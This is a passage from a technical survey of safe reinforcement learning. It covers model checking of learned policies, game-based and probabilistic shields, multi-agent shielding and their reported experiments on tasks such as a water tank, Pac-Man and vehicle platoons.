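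Wang and colleagues prove a limit on the error, but their program repeats the test after every sample with intervals calculated for a single test, so Kueffner and colleagues' objection seems to apply here too. The problem extends beyond MDPs. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) found that many tools for statistical model checking use methods that give wrong results more often than their stated error rates.

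### Learning to find violations

A 2009 search method cited by Gu and colleagues uses learning in model checking only to find faults. An agent generates runs of a concurrent system and learns from rewards which choices are likely to lead to a violation of a temporal property. The reward rule is based on fairness, the requirement that a system not ignore any of its components forever. The aim is to find a counterexample before memory runs out, and in the experiments the method easily outperformed classic model checking.

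A violation found this way is conclusive because anyone can replay the run, but a search that finds none proves nothing about the runs it did not generate. In that case, the 2009 method gives a statistical measure of correctness based on the number of runs.

This measure, like any estimate from sampled runs, describes the distribution that generated the runs, not the system under every possible order of events. A violation that requires one particular order may almost never appear in the samples. Learning adds another problem because the agent changes its choices from run to run, so the runs no longer come from a single distribution. Upper and lower bounds avoid both problems because they account for the parts of the system the program has not yet visited.

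POSTECH's 2026 project *RL-based Heuristics Learning for Model Checking* trains on a small system and then searches larger ones. In its example, the dining philosophers can deadlock when each holds one fork and waits for another fork. The researchers describe every state by the same 13 true-or-false conditions, however many philosophers there are, and train for 500 episodes with three. The search then explores the states with the highest learned scores first. The table shows how many states the search explored before it found a deadlock.

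| Philosophers | Breadth-first search | Random order | Q-table | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 341 | 185 | 70 | 58 |
| 7 | 26,333 | 9,498 | 884 | 308 |
| 10 | 1,853,449 | 93,459 | 16,783 | 1,939 |

With ten philosophers, the network found the deadlock in 0.7 seconds, while the Q-table took 11 seconds and breadth-first search took over nine minutes. The Q-table was slower than the network because only 0.2% of the abstract states in the larger system had appeared in training, and it gives all others a score of 0. With four philosophers, the network was the slowest of the four methods because querying it took longer than exploring a few hundred states.

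The learned scores change only the order in which the program explores states. If the system had no deadlock, the program would have to visit every reachable state to prove it, and the network queries would make that slower than an ordinary search.

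## Shields computed from a game against the environment

A model checker examines a policy after training, so it cannot prevent accidents during training. These accidents are harmless in a simulator, but an agent that learns on real equipment may damage it before there is any policy to check. A shield restricts the agent's actions from the first training step onward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes a shield before learning begins, using a safety specification and an abstract model of the environment.

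### A water tank as a game

The running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second while the inlet valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out every second whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

The agent has to keep the heater's energy use low. Nobody knows in advance how energy use depends on the water level, so the agent learns this from experience. Computing the shield requires only the flow limits.

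An automaton with six states represents the specification by tracking how long the valve has been open or closed. The abstraction divides the water level into 100 bands of one litre and lists which bands can follow each action. Combining the automaton with the abstraction gives 6 × 100 = 600 states. Adding one state for failure and one for any behaviour that the abstraction rules out brings the total to 602.

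In the game, the environment picks the flows within their limits, and the agent sets the valve. The game has no probabilities, so a flow that almost never occurs counts as much as a common one.

### The winning region

The winning region W is the set of states from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. The program starts with all safe states and repeatedly removes those in which the agent has no good option. For an MDP, the computation is

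W₀ = the safe states,

Wₖ₊₁ = { s in Wₖ : some action in s has all its possible successors in Wₖ },

where a successor is possible if its probability is above zero. Round k removes the states from which the environment can force a failure in k steps but no sooner. The sets only shrink and the number of states is finite, so at some point a round removes nothing. The remaining set is W, the greatest fixed point of this computation. In each state of W, the shield allows exactly those actions whose possible successors all lie in W.

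In the tank, a level below 1 litre counts as dry. At the low end, the computation goes as follows.

1. Round 1 removes the states with 1 to 2 litres in which the valve must stay closed for at least one more second, because another litre may flow out.
2. Round 2 removes the state with 2 to 3 litres in which the valve must stay closed for two more seconds. One second later, the tank may be in a state that round 1 removed.
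3. With 3 to 4 litres and a valve that has been open long enough to close, the state stays in W because the agent can leave the valve open. Closing it could lead to the state that round 2 removed, so the shield blocks "close".

The shield therefore prevents the agent from closing an open valve until the level reaches 4 litres. Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, which can add 6 litres. The specification allows at most 99 litres, so the shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres.

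### The vehicle has no shield

In the four-state example, the same computation removes everything except goal.

| Round | States that remain | Reason for the removal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | start, midway, goal | crash is unsafe |
| 1 | start, goal | at midway, both "careful" and "fast" can crash |
| 2 | goal | at start, "short" can crash and "long" leads to midway |

The start state lies outside the winning region, so no shield can guarantee that the vehicle never crashes. The computation treats a crash probability of 0.01 the same as one of 0.10, so a shield that tolerates a limited risk has to use the probabilities.

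If midway also has an action "back" that leads to start, all three states stay in W, and the shield allows only "long" at start and "back" at midway. The vehicle then never arrives, because this kind of shield enforces safety properties and cannot make the agent finish its task.

### What the shield guarantees

All states in W are safe, and any run that starts in W and follows the shield stays in W, because every allowed action leads only to states in W. Every state in W allows at least one action, so the agent never gets stuck. This holds however the agent picks among the allowed actions, so it covers untrained networks, exploratory actions and policies that engineers retrain later. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) state the result for MDPs in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, where every run of any policy under the shield is safe if it starts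 in a winning state.

It also covers a network whose observations an attacker has altered, as long as the shield itself receives the true state.

The guarantee requires an abstraction that allows everything the real environment can do. The abstraction may also allow behaviour that the environment never produces, so it can be coarse, and it can have finitely many states even if the environment has infinitely many. The game doesn't use transition probabilities, so errors in them do no harm, but a single missing transition can void the guarantee. For example, if 3 litres per second could flow into the tank and the abstraction omitted this, a valve opened at 93 litres might cause an overflow.

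Alshiekh and colleagues count the game as won by the shield once the environment does something the abstraction excludes. This is reasonable when computing the shield, since it has to work only in environments that fit the abstraction. But after such a deviation the shield need not block anything, so engineers would need a separate fallback.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, that action creates a risk of failure that no later choice can remove. The real environment may be safer. For example, if the real tank never lost more than half a litre per second, the agent could safely let the level fall further than the shield allows. A coarser abstraction makes the game smaller, but the resulting shield usually blocks more actions that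 are harmless in reality.

The main drawback is that the program has to solve the game over all of the agent's choices, before any policy can narrow them. In COOL-MC's Taxi benchmark, a shield computed from the same model would have to account for every state, not just the few that the trained policy reaches. The abstraction can reduce this work by leaving out variables that do not affect safety, such as the tank's energy use, but it must keep those that do, such as the positions of several vehicles that might collide.

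### Before or after the agent's choice

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. The result is an ordinary MDP with the unsafe actions removed, so a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges here. In general, the agent must also observe the shield's state. In a water tank, for example, the water level alone does not determine whether the agent may close the valve.

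A post-posed shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe. It can also protect a finished policy, which needs no information about the shield. During training, the designer must decide what the agent should learn from a rejected choice. Suppose the agent proposes "close" at 3 litres, and the shield keeps the valve open instead. The agent updates its score for "open" with the reward it receives, and the designer can treat "close" in two ways.

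- The designer can attach a penalty to it. The agent then learns to avoid the action without ever causing a failure, but nothing guarantees that the final policy is free of unsafe choices.
- The designer can give it the same reward as the replacement. The agent then has no reason to stop proposing it, since the shield corrects it every time.

Either way, the shield has to stay in place after training. The convergence argument also requires the shield to choose replacement actions by a fixed rule, because otherwise the agent would be learning in an environment that keeps changing.

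The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. If the list has three actions and all are unsafe, the agent can make four updates in a single step, one for each rejected action and one for the shield's replacement.

### Six experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on small tasks, using a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory. The conference version, published in 2018, adds a maze game modelled on Pac-Man.

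| Task | What the shield prevents | Time to compute the shield | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9×9 grid | crashes, and more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s | faster learning |
| Robot on a 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | crashes | 0.6 s | best route found in one of four set-ups |
| Car driving round a block | hitting a wall | 2 s | faster learning and no crashes |
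| Water tank | overflow, running dry and early valve changes | under 1 s | optimal policy reached much sooner |
| Pac-Man maze, 18×5 | collisions with the ghost | under 7 s | maze cleared from the first episode |
| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | running out of oxygen, and surfacing too early without divers | not reported | no violations, performance unchanged |

Without a shield, the car was still crashing at the end of training. On the 9×9 grid, an agent trained without a shield but with a large penalty for unsafe actions learned no faster and never reached the highest reward.

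On the 15×9 grid, the treatment of rejected actions affected what the agent learned. The robot found the best route only when it submitted a ranking of three actions and received no penalty for rejected ones. When it submitted single actions or was penalized for rejected ones, it settled on a longer route. All these policies were equally safe.

The shields took seconds to compute, partly because they track few variables. The car drives in an area of 480×480 pixels, but its shield's only input is which sides of the car are within 60 pixels of a wall. In Seaquest, the agent learns from screen images, while the shield reads the depth, the oxygen supply and the number of divers directly from the simulator. A real submarine would need reliable sensors for these quantities. The experiments support the claim that a simple shield can protect a complicated learner, but they do not test specifications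 with many interacting variables.

### UPPAAL Stratego: safety first, then learning

UPPAAL Stratego normally works in the same order, the reverse of MoCReL's. *SOS* (2019) describes this workflow for models with probabilities and continuous variables.

1. Drop the probabilities, which turns the model into a timed game.
2. Solve the game by exhaustive search. The result is a permissive policy that lists the safe actions in each state.
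3. Put the probabilities back and remove all actions that the policy does not allow.
4. Use reinforcement learning in the restricted model to find a policy with a low cost.

*Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (Wen, Ehlers and Topcu, 2015) introduced an earlier method for finite games that also learns within a permissive policy. According to Alshiekh and colleagues, this method does not work with function approximation, such as neural networks.

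A safety property always has a single most permissive policy. If two shields allow different actions, a combined shield can allow both, since each action leads to a state from which the agent can stay safe. This doesn't hold for liveness properties, because a policy that always allows the agent to delay also allows it to delay endlessly, like the truck that could drive round the block forever.

*CommonUppRoad* (Gu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) compares the two orders of work on traffic scenarios. Its tool converts scenarios from CommonRoad, an open-source collection for research on autonomous driving, into timed games in which the car must never leave the road or collide. In ten scenarios, with runs limited to ten time units and goals close to the start, computing the permissive policy took between 0.05 and 29 seconds, and learning within it took between 1.3 and 25 seconds. The slowest scenario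 was the only one in which other moving vehicles stayed close to the car.

In one scenario, the time for the exhaustive search grew exponentially with the length of the runs, while the time for learning within the resulting safe policy grew linearly. Learning without a safe policy and then checking the result took less time in its final round than the exhaustive search, but the whole process can take longer when the earlier rounds, in which the learned policy failed its check, are included. However, learning first remains possible when the game is too large to solve, as it was for six vehicles in the quarry.

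Unlike MoCReL, the exhaustive search can also show that no safe policy exists. But a policy learned within the safe policy is still not guaranteed to reach the goal. Gu and colleagues express reaching the goal as a separate liveness query, so an engineer who needs that guarantee also has to run a check after learning.

### One shield per agent

The computation needed to build a shield for a team grows quickly with the number of agents. Brorholt and colleagues study a platoon in which each car must stay more than 0 and less than 200 metres behind the one in front. Every second, each car speeds up by 2 m/s, slows down by 2 m/s or keeps its speed, and speeds stay between −10 and 20 m/s. With speeds in steps of 2 m/s and distances in whole metres, two cars have roughly 51,000 combinations of speed and distance, and three cars have roughly 162 million.

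A separate shield for each car needs only that car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. For most cars, however, no such shield exists on its own, because a car cannot prevent the one behind from hitting it, and after a collision it stops and can no longer control its distance to the car in front.

Brorholt and colleagues solve this with assume-guarantee reasoning. The rearmost car's shield guarantees that its car will not hit the one ahead. The shield of the car ahead can assume this guarantee and provide its own to the next car, and so on up the platoon. Each guarantee relies only on earlier ones, which prevents circular arguments. The cars do not have to communicate on the road.

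For three cars, two of them agents, the researchers stopped computing a joint shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. When they reduced the maximum distance to 50 metres, the joint shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For the full 200 metres, one separate shield took 6.5 seconds, and the researchers reused it for all nine agents in a platoon of ten cars.

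They also trained the policies one car at a time, with each car learning behind others whose policies were already fixed. The cost, the sum of the distances between the cars, was 26,435, compared with 71,871 for random driving under the shield. A single policy for all nine agents barely improved on random driving.

The safety guarantee for the platoon remains absolute, but the method rules out some safe behaviour. Separate shields must block some actions that a joint shield could allow by taking into account what the other cars will do at the same moment. Training one car at a time also does not guarantee the lowest total cost, since each car minimises only its own. Engineers have to find suitable guarantees by hand and put them in an order without cycles.

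### Promises that depend on each other

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) removes the need for such an order. Its example of lost coordination has two agents that each choose 0 or 1. Only the combination (1, 1) is unsafe, and (1, 0) earns the best reward. If each agent has a separate shield that must ensure safety whatever the other agent does, both shields can allow only 0, and the agents miss the best reward. If agent 2 commits to always choosing 0, agent 1's shield can also allow 1.

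A contract contains one such promise for each agent, and together the promises must imply the safety specification. To certify a contract, the program tracks the state of the environment and the state of an automaton for each promise. It starts with all combined states and repeats the winning-region computation with a stricter condition. In each round, it keeps a state only if no promise is broken there and it can give each agent a non-empty set of actions such that every combination of the agents' allowed actions leads only to remaining states. The agents may rely on one another's promises because the program certifies all the promises together.

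In the benchmark Pressure Plate, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through. Until it reaches the goal, the runner must always be able to get back. Without promises from the two holders, its shield must work even if they step off at any moment, so it keeps the runner away from the doors. Under the contract, both holders promise to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal.

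The experiments covered six environments. In three of them, including Pressure Plate and a robotic warehouse, the chosen specification allows no separate shields without contracts. Where separate shields exist without contracts, adding contracts increased the reward and brought it close to that of a shielded learner that controls all agents centrally.

The computation still covers the joint state of all agents and must be repeated for every candidate contract, so it lacks the savings that Brorholt and colleagues achieved. It does remove the need for central control while the agents act. The program compiles a library of certified contracts in advance, and a selection algorithm tries them during training and favours those with high rewards. The algorithm switches contracts only between episodes, so every episode is safe. The agents can reach the best safe policy only if some contract in the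 library allows it, and Adalat and colleagues limit the promises to very short formulas. They also have no proof that the algorithm settles on the best contract.

### Decision trees and continuous variables

A policy also has to fit into the controller that runs it. UPPAAL stores a learned policy as one decision tree per action, whose leaves give the action's score in different regions of the state space. Gu and colleagues merge these into a single tree that returns an action directly. Their program goes through all the leaves from best score to worst and assigns each leaf's action to whatever part of its region is still free. The merged tree picks the same actions as the original trees, so it keeps any safety guarantee they had. A smaller tree that only approximates a policy or a shield could allow an unsafe action, so it would need a new check.

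Continuous variables such as speed or water level make the game infinite unless the abstraction groups their values. *Learning Safe and Optimal Control Strategies for Storm Water Detention Ponds* (2021) applies Stratego's workflow to such a system. During learning, Stratego divides the continuous states into regions and refines the division. A poor division can make the policy perform worse but cannot make it unsafe, because the permissive policy has already removed the unsafe actions.

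Errors matter more in the safety part. In CommonUppRoad, differential equations describe the car's motion, but the planner samples the car's position and picks an action only once per period. The tool approximates vehicles by circles and requires a minimum distance between them. If the model checks for collisions only at the sampled positions, this distance must be large enough to cover any movement between two samples. Otherwise two vehicles could touch and separate again without the model recording a collision.

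## Probabilistic shields: limiting risk while the agent learns

A shield computed from a game against the environment doesn't account for how likely a crash is, so no such shield exists for the vehicle in the four-state example. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) describes a shield that uses these probabilities. It blocks an action if its risk is too much higher than that of the safest action available in the same state. The safest action is never blocked, so the agent always has an action available.

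### The threshold rule

A model checker first computes the lowest risk that the agent can still achieve after each action. Write best(s) for the lowest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching an unsafe state from s. The risk of an action is then

risk(s, a) = Σ over s' of [ T(s, a, s') · best(s') ],

and best(s) is the smallest of these values over the actions in s. For a chosen δ between 0 and 1, the shield allows action a in state s if

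δ · risk(s, a) ≤ best(s).

The risk of an allowed action is therefore at most 1/δ times the lowest risk. The shield allows only the safest actions when δ = 1 and blocks nothing when δ = 0. In the vehicle example, the lowest risk is 0.01 at start and at midway.

| δ | Highest risk allowed | Actions blocked | Worst crash probability under the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | "short" and "fast" | 0.01 |
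| 0.5 | 0.02 | "short" and "fast" | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | "fast" | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | none | 0.10 |

Because the rule uses a ratio, the extra risk it allows grows with the risk of the safest action. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every action that has some, for any δ above 0. If the safest action leads to a crash with probability 0.5, then δ = 0.5 also allows an action that is certain to lead to one.

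The rule also does not depend on the limit in the specification. If the limit on the crash probability is 0.10, all the vehicle's policies comply, but a shield with δ = 0.5 still blocks "short" and "fast". If the limit is 0.02, a shield with δ = 0.2 lets the vehicle exceed it. The designer has to find a suitable δ for each model, which *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes as hard.

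### Small risks that add up

The shield calculates the risk of an action as if the agent will make the safest choices afterwards. With δ = 0.1, for instance, the shield rates "long" at 0.01 because the vehicle could drive "careful" at midway. But the shield also allows "fast" there, which leads to a crash with probability 0.10.

Heck and colleagues give an example in which an agent makes two decisions, each between a safe path and a shortcut that crashes with probability 0.1. It then faces an unavoidable crash risk of 0.1. At each decision, the lowest possible risk from there on is 0.1, and taking one shortcut raises it to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. A shield with δ = 0.5 allows each shortcut because 0.5 × 0.19 is below 0.1, but an agent that takes both crashes with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. With 20 such decisions, the shield would still allow every shortcut, and an agent that took them all would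 crash with probability 0.89.

In other models the risk can grow faster, because each allowed decision can multiply the lowest achievable risk by up to 1/δ. If δ = 0.5 and the lowest achievable risk starts at 0.01, six decisions can raise it to 0.64.

Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can violate the specification with high probability. They also describe a stricter rule that allows an action only if the highest risk that could follow it is below a fixed limit. This rule can leave the agent with no allowed action. With a limit of 0.02, it would block "short", whose risk is 0.05. It would also block "long", because the vehicle might drive "fast" afterwards, even though going "long" and then "careful" has a risk of only 0.01.

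### How the model stays small

In the main application, an agent moves through a maze or a warehouse among other moving agents, such as the ghosts in Pac-Man. The shield needs a model of how those agents behave. Jansen and colleagues observe each one in small mazes and count how often it takes each turn, given the main agent's rough position, such as near or far, north or south. These frequencies become the probabilities in the model. A turn that a ghost never took during the observations gets probability 0, so the shield's risk calculation leaves it out.

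The full model would have to record which dots Pac-Man has eaten, since the dots determine the reward. The dots don't affect whether a ghost catches him, so the safety model leaves them out. For the classic maze, this reduces the model from about 10^50 states to about 10^12. That is still far too many to check at once, so Jansen and colleagues simplify it in four more ways.

- They count only violations within the next 10 steps.
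- They compute the shield separately for each state, which requires only the states that the agents can reach from there in 10 steps. This works because the shield never removes the safest action, so blocking actions in one state does not change the lowest risk in another.
- They ignore ghosts that are too far away to reach Pac-Man within those steps.
- They compute the risk from each ghost separately and then combine the results as if the risks were independent.

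Ignoring distant ghosts adds no error beyond that from the 10-step limit. But assessing each ghost separately can miss a danger. Suppose Pac-Man is in a corridor with a ghost approaching from each end. He can escape either ghost by running towards the other, so the risk from each alone is 0. The combined estimate is therefore also 0, even though he is trapped.

The 10-step limit has advantages besides speed. Over unlimited time, the probability of a violation in these models is often 1 whatever the agent does, so the rule could not distinguish between actions. Errors in the learned behaviour of the ghosts also add up over longer periods. However, the shield allows actions whose danger lies more than 10 steps ahead.

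Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured the harm a short horizon can do. In their task "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one that may end badly, then follows it for 100 steps. In "gravity", it collects rewards near a gravity well that can pull it in. The table shows how often the trained policies ended in an unsafe state, with the average reward in brackets.

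| Steps the shield looks ahead | Crossroads | Gravity |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% (9.57) | 47.1% (24.61) |
| 25 | 40.1% (9.57) | 21.5% (22.16) |
| 75 | 40.1% (9.57) | 6.9% (13.55) |
| 100 | 0.0% (5.12) | 4.0% (8.27) |
| 200 | 0.0% (5.12) | 1.5% (1.24) |

In the crossroads task, a shield that looked 75 steps ahead protected the agent no better than one that looked 6 steps ahead. In the other three tasks, how far the shield looked ahead made little difference to safety, so an engineer has to know how late danger can arise.

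### Pac-Man and the warehouse

Jansen and colleagues trained a Pac-Man agent for 300 games with and without a shield. The agent earned 10 points for each dot and lost 1 point per step. A game ended when the agent had eaten all the dots, for a gain of 500 points, or when a ghost caught it, for a loss of 500. The scores and win rates are averages over training.

| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Score without and with shield | Win rate without and with shield |
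|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7 | 1 | 10 min | −360, 535 | 4%, 84% |
| 17×6 | 2 | 18 min | −196, 254 | 4%, 40% |
| 17×10 | 3 | 61 min | −221, −41 | 1%, 7% |
| 27×25 | 4 | 5.5 h | −129, 340 | 0%, 0% |

The shield made a large difference in the smallest maze, but in the largest one Pac-Man still almost never won. Since a game could only end in a win or a capture, the ghosts must have caught him almost every time. His average score of 340 means he ate more than 84 dots before being caught. The shield delayed his capture but did not prevent it because, as Jansen and colleagues explain, looking 10 steps ahead is not enough to keep three or four ghosts from surrounding him.

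In the warehouse, a forklift has to deliver packages without hitting other forklifts in narrow corridors. The shield covers only the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic is heaviest.

| Crossings with a shield | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | −186 | −27.6 | 303 | 420 |
| Runs that delivered everything | 16% | 31% | 59% | 71% |

Shielding more than eight crossings helped very little. A designer who knows where the danger is can therefore save much of the computation.

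Jansen and colleagues conclude that learning with a shield takes orders of magnitude fewer games. The averages show much better play early in training, but 300 games are too few to tell how well the unshielded agents would have played with more training. The agents were also simple. Pac-Man's policy used only three features, including the distance to the nearest dot and whether a ghost was one step away.

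The experiments do not show the exact risk of the trained policies either. Even the limit on a single decision varied, because the shield loosened it by lowering δ whenever the agent stopped making progress and restored δ afterwards.

### Checking only the states just ahead

A shield computed in advance may cover mostly states that the agent never reaches. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead computes the shield while the agent is running. For the states that the agent is about to reach, the shield evaluates actions by looking a limited number of steps ahead.

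The times for Pac-Man suggest that computing shields while the agent operates can be practical. The largest maze needed 269,426 model checks, but each took 0.07 seconds on average, and in the slowest maze the average was 0.18 seconds. A forklift that spends several seconds in a corridor could have the shield for the next crossing ready when it arrives, but these checks would be too slow for an agent that must decide every few milliseconds.

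An online shield and a check of a trained policy both avoid exploring most of the model. The check follows only the actions the policy takes, for the whole length of the run. The online shield starts from the agent's current position and must consider every action at each step, but it looks only a few steps ahead. Because it considers every action, the number of states can grow much faster with each step than under a fixed policy.

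The online shield works for an untrained policy and stays valid after retraining. But an engineer cannot use it to find out before deployment how likely a whole run is to end in a crash.

### A limit on the whole run

Heck and colleagues looked for shields that guarantee the risk over a whole run stays within a limit. They prove that such a shield cannot also allow every acceptable policy, although a game-based shield can do both when the limit is 0.

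The proof uses a small model in which a random event sends a vehicle north or south with equal probability. On each road the vehicle can drive safely or crash deliberately, and the specification limits the crash probability to 0.5. A policy that crashes on only one of the roads complies, but a policy that crashes on both does not. When the vehicle is in the north and chooses to crash, the shield has no information about what the vehicle would have done in the south.

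1. If the shield blocks the crash, it interferes with the policy that crashes only in the north, which complies.
2. If it allows the crash, it must block a crash in the south to keep the limit. It then interferes with the policy that crashes only there, which also complies.

A shield can deal with this by making an assumption about the roads not taken. The optimistic shield by Heck and colleagues starts with a risk budget, the permitted risk minus the lowest achievable risk. In every state s along the run, an action a uses up

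P(reaching this point) · [ risk(s, a) − best(s) ].

Once an action would exceed the budget, the shield allows only the safest actions. For the vehicle in the four-state example, a limit of 0.06 gives a budget of 0.05. The shield therefore allows "short", which uses 0.04, and blocks "fast", which would use 0.09. Unlike the δ rule, this calculation starts from the limit the engineer wants.

The optimistic shield never interferes with a policy that complies, but it can also allow policies that don't. In the model with two roads, a crash in the north uses 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is the entire budget. A crash in the south also uses 0.5. Since no single run visits both roads, the shield allows both crashes, and the vehicle always crashes.

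The pessimistic shield instead uses the worst possible behaviour on every other path in its calculation. It guarantees that the limit holds, but was overly conservative in the experiments.

Heck and colleagues therefore also build shields from records of what the agent tries to do. The procedure starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions. For each recorded choice, with the history that led to it, the procedure computes the highest crash probability that the shield would permit if it also allowed that choice. If this probability is within the limit, the procedure adds the choice to the shield. In the model with two roads, the shield allows whichever crash appears first in the records and blocks the other, so the order of the records affects which policies the agent can follow later.

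The shield can also grow while the agent is running, as long as it changes only between episodes. If it changed at every step, it could allow the crash in the north on a run that goes north and the crash in the south on a run that goes south, which would break the guarantee.

### Checking agents with and without a shield

To test these shields, Heck and colleagues added them to trained agents, built the Markov chain induced by each agent and its shield, and used Storm to compute the probability of a crash over 50 steps. They also report each agent's risk without a shield for comparison.

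The tasks include a slippery corridor with a pit, a battery-powered device that serves requests, and drone deliveries on two maps. "Greedy" agents ignore safety, while "timid" ones have learned to prefer safe choices. The additive shield in the table limits the difference between an action's risk and the lowest risk, rather than their ratio. The constructed shield was built from a million recorded steps. Each cell for these two shields gives the risk and the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

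| Task and agent | Limit | Risk without shield | Share allowed by a shield with only the safest actions | Additive shield | Constructed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 0.1 | 0.125 | 2% | 0, 2% | 0.100, 20% |
| Device, greedy | 0.05 | 0.479 | 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.050, 85% |
| Small drone map, greedy | 0.2 | 0.240 | 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.200, 66% |
| Large drone map, greedy | 0.05 | 0.912 | 16% | 0, 16% | 0.050, 26% |
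| Large drone map, greedy | 0.2 | 0.912 | 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.200, 74% |
| Small drone map, timid | 0.2 | 0.014 | 55% | 0.014, 100% | 0.011, 86% |

The additive shield often either blocked every risky choice or blocked nothing. In the second and third rows, it left the agent's risk above the limit. The constructed shield always kept the risk within the limit and usually allowed more than the other safe shields. In the fifth row, however, the additive shield happened to stay within the limit while allowing more.

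The original form of the rule, which uses the ratio, did no better. The lowest achievable risk is 0 in all these tasks, so this form blocked every risky choice regardless of δ.

The last row shows an advantage of checking over shielding. The timid agent's risk is 0.014, so it passes the check and an engineer can deploy it unchanged. The constructed shield still overrules 14% of the agent's choices, probably because many of the histories do not appear in the records. The greedy agents fail the check, but the shield makes them comply without retraining.

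The guarantee requires full knowledge of the model and enough memory for the shield to distinguish between histories. In these tests, the shield needed up to about 400 MB and handled between 1,600 and 2,300 queries per second. Versions that used only the current state were often much more restrictive, though on the device they sometimes allowed more. The researchers added these shields after the agents had finished training, so the results do not show how such a shield affects learning.

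### When the agent has to learn the probabilities too

A designer may know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Brorholt and colleagues therefore improve the shield while the agent learns. Their program counts the outcomes of every action and, by default, recomputes the shield after every 1,000 training runs. It expresses the uncertainty as a range for each probability. The shield in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* also uses such ranges, but works from a fixed dataset.

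This shield allows an action if the agent can still stay safe for the next 100 steps with probability at least 0.95. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose probability is within 0.01 of the highest. For the vehicle with known probabilities, it would allow "short" and "careful" and block "fast".

When a probability is known only as a range, the designer has to choose which end of the range the shield uses. If an action leads to an accident with a probability between 0.10 and 0.30 and the limit is 0.20, a robust shield blocks it and an optimistic one allows it. A robust shield can stop the agent from ever gathering the data that would show an action to be harmless. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent pick any action at random in 5% of steps, including blocked ones, so the shield does not fully protect the agent during training.

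The protection is also weakest at the beginning. Before the vehicle has tried anything, "short" and "long" might each lead to an almost certain crash. Neither is clearly safer, so a robust shield with very wide ranges would not block either one.

After training, Brorholt and colleagues used PRISM to compute the exact probability that the final policy produces an unsafe run. They repeated each experiment 100 times. In gravity, policies trained without a shield were unsafe in 99.2% of runs, despite a penalty for accidents, and earned an average reward of 30.35. With a shield computed from the true probabilities, the figures were 4.5% and 19.86. With the learned shield, they were about 4% and 8.27. The learned shield was therefore about as safe as the ideal one, but the agent earned less than half as much reward with it.

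In a task where an aircraft has to avoid another one, the final check found that policies trained with the learned shield were unsafe in 8.3% of runs, although the shield is meant to keep the risk to at most 5% at each decision. An engineer who relied on the 5% setting would have missed this. The other aircraft moves at random, so its behaviour takes more data to learn, and the shield mostly had to fall back on the least bad action. The robust shield also kept the agent on a mediocre route it had found early, because the shield had less information about the alternatives.

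Updating the shield more often did not reliably make the policies safer. In the aircraft task, policies were unsafe in 12.9% of runs when the shield was updated every 250 runs, and in 7.0% when it was updated every 2,000. In the gravity task, the more frequent updates gave the safer policies, with 0.0% of runs unsafe compared with 8.2%. Each update also changes which actions the agent can take, so in three of the five tasks the reward fell after the first update and recovered only as the policy adapted.

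### Shields that read noisy sensors

The shields by Jansen, Heck, Brorholt and their colleagues all receive the true state. A real vehicle may have only an estimate from a camera, such as a 0.3 probability of an obstacle ahead, so a shield cannot look up whether driving forward is safe.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) addresses this with a shield that computes a safer policy from the noisy readings and the agent's policy. The designer writes the safety rules as a logic program with probabilities, so an action no longer has to count as either safe or unsafe. The calculation is differentiable, so algorithms such as PPO can train the network through the shield. The paper claims that this kind of training has convergence guarantees that shields which reject actions lack. However, convergence alone does not limit the risk of a run.
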